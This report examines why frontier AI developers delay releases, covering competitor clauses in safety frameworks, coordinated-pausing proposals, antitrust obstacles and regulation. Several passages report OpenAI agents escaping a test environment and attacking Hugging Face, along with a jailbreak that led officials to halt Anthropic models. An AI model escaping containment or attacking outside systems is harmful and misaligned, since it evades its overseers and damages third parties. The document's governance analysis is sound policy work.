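| Two weeks after the July attack | Some training of its latest models | No new model |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No new model |
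| 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its frontier models | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 28 September to mid-November | An improved Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Cyber (restricted) |

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, one day after the cancellation. It said the model offered "near-Astra intelligence" for coding and professional work at a fifth of Astra's standard price. Many customers would have preferred that to a modest improvement in the most expensive model, so the launch probably made up for much of what OpenAI lost by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra.

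No published figure measures the remaining loss separately. OpenAI is not listed and, unlike Alphabet, does not publish quarterly accounts. Its latest count of ChatGPT users dates from September, and Comscore's estimates of prompt shares end in June, so neither covers the relevant weeks.

Rankings are slightly more useful. Gemini 4 Carbon overtook GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index on 28 October. GPT-6.1 Astra might have scored higher, but OpenAI never released it, so no one else could test it. If OpenAI did lose a place as a result, it had a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to compete for that place within three weeks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

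Only OpenAI's fundraising suggests that the pauses did it greater harm. In late September, Reuters cited an earlier Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Bloomberg reports that by November it was raising money at $1.25 trillion and had put off its stock market listing until 2027. Meanwhile, Anthropic went ahead with its own listing. If the pauses caused OpenAI to list later, they gave its closest rival a real advantage. But companies often seek higher valuations than they get, and OpenAI also faced dozens of lawsuits. Investors may also have worried more about the break-ins than about the pauses that followed, in which case continuing without a pause could have lowered the valuation further.

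### Google and Meta in the same months

OpenAI's losses were probably smaller because some competitors were holding models back too. In the release game, a firm that waits does better if its rival also waits. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access on 30 September and opened it to paying customers thirteen days later, on 13 October. Carbon's wait, a few weeks after that, was the same length. Google had not agreed to wait, though, and Argon's slow start was partly due to a shortage of computing capacity.

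Meta also delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, mentioned this in September while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The position is coherent because, if each company stops its own dangerous models, a general slowdown is unnecessary and companies with safe models can keep improving them. It also suits a company trying to catch up, since a general slowdown would preserve the leaders' advantage.

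The weakness of Zuckerberg's position is that it relies on every company to recognise a dangerous model in time. OpenAI recognised the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before release, but it did not recognise the danger of the models that attacked Hugging Face until after the attack, and those models were not on sale.

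## Existing promises to wait, and the clauses that cancel them

To recognise dangerous models in time, most leading developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that certain capabilities require before a model is trained or released. Before a company has a finished model and customers asking for it, it can use a framework to decide what would make it wait. But the largest developers have also included competitor clauses, which let them reconsider if a rival is less careful.

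### From threshold to delay

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if, for example, it can automate attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

OpenAI then tests whether a model has crossed a threshold. It uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Automated tests come first, and experts may investigate further. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results.

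If the model has reached High, OpenAI must not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. These safeguards may include training the model to refuse, monitoring users or restricting access. If the model has reached Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would therefore not have required Google to hold back LaMDA because of its toxic replies, and it does not cover the kind of harm that families allege Character.AI caused.

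The company also decides what "sufficiently" means. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the sections on safeguards don't state how certain OpenAI must be that those safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

GPT-6 Astra tested the duty. The 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for Critical models. In August 2026, when OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, it was still defining stronger security requirements. It let some Astra training and evaluation continue under the new controls and kept a significant number of other jobs paused. The framework probably contributed to a real delay. But OpenAI was writing the standard while it had a valuable model waiting, which is when a company has the most to gain from a lenient standard.

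### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

OpenAI added its competitor clause in the same 2025 version. The clause applies if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements in that area of capability, but only if it

- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
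- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause. The conditions are fairly demanding, though, and the first may be hard to meet, because a company that doesn't know its rivals' standards can hardly confirm rigorously that they are lower. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

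A less noticed passage in OpenAI's framework may matter more than the clause. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much weight it gave this risk. A careless rival could therefore influence a release decision without OpenAI using the clause and without the public finding out.

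OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document for complying with Californian and European law. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable, with no exception for what rivals do. It also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so this promise is harder to ignore than a voluntary one, though OpenAI still decides what risk is acceptable.

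### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic made a stronger promise in 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarised it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund describe this as a commitment to pause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Since October 2024, however, a footnote to the pledge had said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to act. The main text read as unconditional, and many people took it that way. When Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, some of them objected that if the company had meant the promise to be conditional, it could have said so plainly from the start.

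Anthropic said it could no longer promise to follow its own recommendations for the industry if others did not, because the risk to society depends on all developers together. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

Money may also have contributed to the rewrite. A week earlier, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reported Amodei's remark that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder. The timing hints at a financial motive, but the argument about competitors could be sincere even if it was also convenient.

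The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), ties its promises to what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
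| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' protection, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

One promise to delay applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, and the other only if all its competitors are careful. Neither applies if Anthropic and two competitors are a few months apart and one of those competitors is careless. This is close to how Amodei describes the actual market.

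The two promises to delay also cover only "highly capable" models. A model meets this definition if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. A model that is excellent at hacking but meets neither condition would not trigger either promise.

Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. The six-week training delay in November suggests that it will sometimes pause, but competitors and the public can't count on that. Anthropic makes one promise that doesn't depend on what rivals do, which is to maintain or improve its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons.

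Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies differ on what happens when the company is unsure about its rivals. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has been careless before it uses its clause, so if it cannot tell, its normal safeguards stay in place. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has good evidence that rivals are far behind or careful. If it cannot tell, it is free to continue. Since companies know little about each other's unreleased models, this difference could determine the outcome in many cases.

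### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was looser than OpenAI's clause. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that the company's adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It did not require Google to confirm that a rival had made a particular release or to stay more careful than that rival.

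Meta's framework from the same month had no explicit competitor clause. It required Meta to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that the company could not prevent by other means. It covered only outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools. If a rival had published a model that made the same attack possible, Meta could have argued that its own model no longer uniquely enabled it.

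OpenAI borrowed some of Meta's criteria but closed part of this loophole. It suggests measuring a new model's dangers against the tools available in 2021, so the baseline doesn't change when rivals release dangerous models. OpenAI can still lower the safeguards it requires, however.

### The case for a competitor clause

The argument for these clauses is that a careful company may lose a lot by waiting and prevent very little harm. If criminals can already get help from one model, withholding a second that offers the same help hinders them only slightly.

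The company that waits also loses income and access to the most advanced models, which it needs to study their dangers. Governments may stop asking for its advice. Anthropic warns that if careful developers pause while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

Opponents fear that the clauses themselves will lead to the same outcome. If every company may lower its standards in response to a rival, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

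An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Companies A, B and C have equally dangerous models. A's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse, B's stop 90% and C's only 60%. A and B both have clauses like OpenAI's. After C releases its model, B loses customers who are tired of having harmless requests refused. B weakens its safeguards so that they stop 61% of attempts, which is still more than C's. A then loses customers to both B and C, and weakens its own safeguards to 62%.

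The second-to-last column gives the chance that an attacker succeeds if he tries only the least protected model, and the last column gives his chance if he tries every available model once. The last column assumes that success with one model doesn't affect his chances with another.

| Stage | A's protection | B's protection | C's protection | Attacker tries the weakest | Attacker tries them all |
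|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before C's release | 95% | 90% | – | 10% | 15% |
| C releases | 95% | 90% | 60% | 40% | 49% |
| B uses its clause | 95% | 61% | 60% | 40% | 65% |
| A uses its clause | 62% | 61% | 60% | 40% | 77% |

If attackers use only C's model, A and B are right that their cuts do no harm. If attackers try all three, the cuts raise the chance of success from 49% to 77%. The actual effect is probably somewhere in between, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

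OpenAI's ban on meaningfully increasing the overall risk would therefore stop B only if B assumed that attackers try several models, and a company that wants to relax its safeguards has a reason not to assume that. The rule about staying more protective than the rival has little effect here, since A and B end up within two points of C. Even the public acknowledgement could backfire, because A would learn from it that B had become a less cautious competitor.

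The most reliable condition for preventing the slide would be a fixed minimum that applies whatever rivals do, like Anthropic's promise on chemical and biological weapons. If A and B could never go below 85%, an attacker who tried all three models would succeed 57% of the time. The conditions could also require a company to estimate the risk as if every rival will use the same excuse. B would then have to justify the final 77%, not just its own increase from 49% to 65%.

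A clause should also expire if C improves its safeguards or withdraws its model, because A and B then no longer have a reason for weaker protection. OpenAI's clause does not require the company to restore the old level. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors can raise its level of protection, but a single careless competitor is enough to suspend that promise.

None of these conditions would make C more careful, because C never made the promise. A and B can limit the damage they add.

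### What companies have promised together

Joint promises could solve this problem if they covered every important developer and someone enforced them. Companies have made several since 2022, but few of those promises deal with waiting.

| Promise | Who made it | Does it require a delay? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment practices, June 2022 | Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs | No | Nobody |
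| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI | Yes, if a company cannot keep risks below its own thresholds | Mainly the company itself |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI | No | The evaluators |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, with President Trump | Not in its reported terms | Outside auditors and company boards |

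Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, published the 2022 practices almost six months before ChatGPT came out. They recommended banning harmful uses, testing models, documenting the models' weaknesses and publishing lessons learned. Anthropic and Google's cloud division expressed support. The practices could make a release safer, but OpenAI could follow all of them and still launch a chatbot two weeks after deciding to speed up its release.

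The Seoul commitments went much further. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The promise has no exception for competitors that are less careful. The signatories included Zhipu, the Chinese company that later made GLM-5.3.

But under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own risk thresholds and can change them. A company that raises its thresholds because of a rival can still claim to be keeping its promise, since the risk is below the new threshold. The commitments ask companies to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk, but they created no inspector or penalty. Some signatories missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a framework.

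The White House Accord is more specific about supervision. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. It is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor can tell a board that the company is breaking its own rules, but would have nothing to object to if those rules allow a release because a competitor has gone first.

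The accord also includes no Chinese developers, so even if all six American companies kept their word, any of them could still cite a Chinese model as a reason to relax its safeguards.

### Who would notice a broken promise

Amodei's September 2026 commitment is aimed at this weakness. He proposed three steps: putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The first is the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment.

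Embedded evaluators could make other promises more believable, though they don't delay anything by themselves. If the same organisation worked inside two companies, it could tell each whether the other had really paused, without revealing technical secrets. It could also help OpenAI confirm whether a rival's safeguards were comparable. This would work only if the companies allowed evaluators to report such findings, and findings from two companies wouldn't show what the whole industry is doing.

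Without outsiders, a company's own staff and directors have to apply the rules. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, executives decide, and a board committee oversees the process. Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

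Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the company's risk reports. If rivals' behaviour is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors, must explicitly approve the report. Anthropic must also describe what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation.

This obstacle is useful because the executives who feel the commercial pressure cannot use the argument on their own authority, but it is not independent. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's share filing that the founders have just over half of the votes on ordinary matters and that, together with employees, they can overrule the trust. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust.

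Outside review is required in fewer cases. Anthropic must arrange it if a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the trust requests it. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and are free to criticise the company in their published findings. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

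### The promise that nobody wrote down

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, people began arguing about a promise that, unlike those above, had no written text. Some people outside the company said its leaders had assured them that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities forward. If so, launching a model that was by some measures ahead of its rivals seemed to break that promise.

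Others doubted that the promise had ever existed. One Anthropic employee, who had been closely involved in the AI safety community since before the company was founded, had hardly heard of the promise before the launch. Someone replied that another employee remembered it as widely known in 2022 but did not want to be quoted publicly. The first employee thought this misdescribed what the colleague had said, and wrote that staff had certainly talked about choosing release dates carefully and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety research, but as general thoughts about strategy, not as commitments.

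Anthropic said publicly in March 2023 that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating them. A reader could take this as a promise never to release the best model, or as a preference that Anthropic would weigh against its need for money.

Everyone in this dispute may well have been honest. An executive may say "we don't plan to push the frontier" to an investor worried about a race, and the investor may remember "we won't". Two years later, neither can prove what the executive said, or whether it covered training a model, releasing it, or only releasing one far ahead of the competition.

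A rival could not have relied on such a promise either. Even if OpenAI had known about the promise in November 2022, when it heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot, it would not have known whether Anthropic was about to launch, because a chatbot no better than existing models might not count as pushing the frontier. OpenAI would have had almost as much reason to hurry.

Anthropic's written pledge to pause did not last either, but the company could not drop it unnoticed. It had to publish the new version, so critics could compare the two texts and quote what had been removed.

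## Proposals for coordinated release

A company can withdraw a promise it made alone, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Several people have therefore proposed that companies wait together, or that governments make them wait. In an early attempt, the Future of Life Institute, which works on dangers from new technology, published an open letter in 2023 asking every laboratory to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that none could be confident the others would follow.

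Anthropic wrote in 2026 that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. It also matters which firms have to wait and what happens to a firm that refuses.

### Coordinated Pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most developed scheme, "Coordinated Pausing", in 2023. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

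1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they have met certain safety thresholds.

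The scheme would require developers to stop when a competitor's model fails a test, which existing safety frameworks do not. If it had been in force in February 2026 and Mythos had failed a test for hacking, Anthropic's competitors would have had to pause too, and Anthropic would have lost little of its lead by waiting four months. But much would have depended on which models counted as "similar". A competitor could have argued that its own model was weaker or worked differently, and only testing that model could have settled the question.

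A developer warned that a rival's model has failed a hacking test also learns that a model with dangerous hacking abilities is possible and that a rival has one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, so the warning could do harm if developers then abandoned the pause.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of coordinated pausing, which differ in what obliges a developer to pause. In the voluntary version, developers promise nothing, and one that doesn't pause faces only public pressure. In a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract with each other and hire a third party to test their models. With a mutual auditor, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside evaluator and promises to pause if the evaluator reports that its own model or a competitor's has failed. Under a legal requirement,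 a developer that refuses to pause breaks the law.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of frontier developers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said survival depended on coordinating to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

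The letter called for tools that would need international coordination to build. Fortune (2026) reports that the laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time and verify that a slowdown was happening. The letter couldn't force anyone to wait, but it made it harder for an executive to claim that staff would never accept a slowdown. Altman told a podcast that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development".

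### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft. A qualified third party would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It would look for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block its release.

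A month later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 95% of the escaped agents ran an internal research model, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, so a power over releases would not have covered most of them. In November Amodei extended the proposed power to training and internal use. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes much of the new outline, which has five principles:

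- **Risk assessment:** a company assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model.
- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier company admits them, as Anthropic has done voluntarily.
- **A speed limit:** a company waits before using a much more capable model to help build later ones.
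- **Pacing the frontier:** Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking models, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, supports the power to block models but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak. His group prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector can measure computing power without deciding whether a model is safe, although a cap would also slow harmless research.

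The speed limit would make a company's own researchers wait before using a new model, and it is easier to apply because the wait has a fixed length. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially. Anthropic's own 14-day rule is a short trial of the idea. The company could still sell the model on the first day, so the law would have to bind customers too. Otherwise, a competitor could buy access and use the model for its own research.

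How much work a company loses during this wait depends on how much the new model helps. If the model made researchers 25% more productive, a company would lose 15 to 23 days of ordinary work by waiting 60 to 90 days. If it doubled their productivity, the company would lose 60 to 90 days. The rule slows a company most when AI is speeding up research most, which is when Amodei thinks companies need to slow down.

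Lifland's group estimated how much each measure would delay future milestones. It assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, however small.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones |
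| One pretraining run postponed by 6 weeks | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

These forecasts are uncertain, and Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low. Still, they suggest that a waiting period is a larger sacrifice than the six-week delay, although Anthropic's November announcement can easily give the opposite impression. Anthropic postponed one run and continued its other research, whereas a waiting period applies to each new model.

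### The Altman–Brockman statement

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his principles, Altman and Brockman offered a starting point for shared standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes two principles. The first is that developers should limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and raise the limit over time. The second is that they should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

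OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If p was always one quarter, the perplexity is 4, and if it was always one half, the perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

An evaluator can calculate perplexity without deciding what counts as dangerous, and OpenAI has promised to publish its own progress on the measure. But companies could compare their results only if they used the same test text and allowed for differences in how their models divide it into pieces. Perplexity also doesn't measure everything that makes a model dangerous. For example, training a model to use tools can make it a much better hacker without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI accepts that it would need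 other evaluations too.

OpenAI wants the requirements for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can see what a model is doing and why. A strict rule of this kind might have delayed OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra, which the company released although it was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

Altman called the limits a "high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot. The statement has no provision for anyone to verify compliance or penalize violations. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had earlier supported an international body that could slow development. Such a body could also verify compliance and impose penalties.

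| | Coordinated Pausing, by agreement | Amodei's blocking power | Amodei's waiting period | OpenAI's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the wait? | A failed test | Unacceptable risk to the public | A much more capable model | Reaching a threshold |
| Who waits? | All parties with similar models | The model's developer | Anyone using it to build frontier models | Any developer that accepts the standard |
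| Who verifies? | A third party | Government or licensed testers, with embedded evaluators | Embedded evaluators could | Nobody named |
| What ends it? | Meeting safety thresholds | Reducing the risk | 60 to 90 days, unless extended | Showing adequate safeguards |
| What if a firm refuses? | It breaks a contract | It breaks the law | It breaks the law | No penalty named |

### Would the rules protect incumbents?

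Many objections come from people who distrust the companies making the proposals. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law alongside the Department of Justice. In September 2026 he said that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption from that law were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, who objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules while protected by a waiver. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the Washington Monthly, calls the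 request a ruse.

Gomez competes with the companies he criticises, but his concern is reasonable. A hypothetical $10 million test would be a trivial expense for Google but a serious one for a start-up. Amodei's computing threshold would exempt small developers until they tried to train a model that could challenge the leaders.

By contrast, a rule that stops a model for being too capable affects the most advanced company first, and the others can catch up while it waits. A cartel of leaders would prefer a rule that stops everyone at once, as Coordinated Pausing does, because such a rule would protect a dominant company from being overtaken, just as it protects a careful one.

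The answer may therefore depend on who decides when all developers must stop. Gomez would have good reason to object if OpenAI and Anthropic decided this between themselves. Abuse would be less likely if a licensed tester with no stake in any developer made the decision and smaller companies could challenge it.

### Why an agreement to wait may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. These normally include agreements to limit output, and a pact between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to postpone their next models would look very much like one.

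Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a poor defence. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition generally produces better results, so the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing that competition was too dangerous in their profession.

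Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not customers. The second reason is weak, since a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer. The size of the possible disaster is a better argument. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, and a winning plaintiff can collect three times its losses.

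Some experts are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and are lawful as ancillary restraints, meaning restrictions that support a legitimate joint project. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports this view and that of John Bergmayer, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies have hurt their case by talking about slowing down. He thinks they could have emphasised joint safety protocols, with slower releases only as a consequence. Holland & Knight similarly argues that a court would treat companies that invest together in safety research but set their own timetables very differently from companies that agree to slow down.

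That advice protects the companies but weakens the pause, because if each sets its own timetable, none can rely on the others to wait. Felstead observes that the commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that make a pause effective are also evidence of an agreement between competitors. He sees little legal risk in the voluntary version of Coordinated Pausing, more in the mutual auditor version, and considerable risk in the pausing agreement. Only a legal requirement avoids the problem, because companies would then be pausing to comply with the law rather than under an agreement with each other.

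The same legal difficulty affects an older promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to start assisting it. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own. But assisting a competitor would require an agreement with it, and Felstead thinks a court might see that agreement as an illegal limit on output.

Competition law can also protect safety. Carmakers that had worked together on technology for reducing emissions agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI developers could misuse a common safety standard in the same way, by agreeing not to exceed it.

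### Exemptions, guidance and mandates

People disagree partly because they have different requests in mind. Amodei asked in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no waiver to talk about safety and had already been working together for several weeks.

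Competition officials mostly agree with Lehane. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. In 2014 his department and the FTC said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this does not settle whether they may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. Companies can probably already warn each other about a dangerous capability, but agreeing on how to respond to it raises a legal problem.

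The government could offer them several kinds of protection:

- **A business review letter:** the Justice Department says how it would respond to a particular plan. This needs no new law.
- **General guidance:** the agencies could replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Customers and state governments could still sue.
- **An exemption:** Congress could amend a 1993 law that makes courts judge joint research contracts by the rule of reason. It now excludes restrictions on marketing and distribution, so Felstead suggests a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.
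- **A mandate:** Congress could require developers to stop when their models cross a threshold.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance would help. One expert feared that if regulators accepted safety as an excuse for reducing competition, companies would soon offer other social goals as excuses. Another thought the government should regulate frontier models directly, because developers had shown that they lacked the incentive to keep the models safe.

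The case for a mandate is the strongest because a mandate removes the antitrust risk and can carry a penalty large enough to change what a firm does in the release game. Guidance might make an agreement lawful, but would not make companies sign it or keep to it. The obstacle to a mandate is political. Felstead called action by Congress the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

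### What existing law can already stop

The European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, the kind chatbots run on. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and tell a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

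The Commission's power is closer to recalling a product than to licensing one. A developer does not need the Commission's approval before a launch, and the Commission cannot stop an American company from releasing a model in the United States. The largest fine equals only about eleven days of revenue, so a company that expected to gain more than that by defying the Commission might be tempted to do so, though it would antagonize the regulator of a very large market.

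American state laws are weaker. Amodei describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws, under which developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. California can also impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation on a large developer that breaks its own published framework, an amount Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

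State attorneys general can also use consumer law, as they have against OpenAI. Courts can order a company to change a product, but they are slow. Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI took seven months to get past the company's first motion to dismiss, and it concerned a chatbot that had been public for two years.

Amodei wants any federal law to leave these tools in place. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying AI regulation should not shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that liability is enough on its own. A court can make a company pay only after the harm is done, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

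### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The American government has already halted frontier models without any of these proposed laws. According to Mowshowitz, the White House used export controls to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, with officials citing a jailbreak. Unlike the delays that companies chose, this halt came after Fable 5 had gone on sale.

As a safety measure, the shutdown had an unclear trigger. Jailbreaks are common, so a rule that halted every model with one could also have halted most of Anthropic's competitors. Officials may have thought this jailbreak unusually dangerous because the model was so good at hacking. But the jailbreak's existence does not show that anyone had used it to cause harm, or that the shutdown prevented any.

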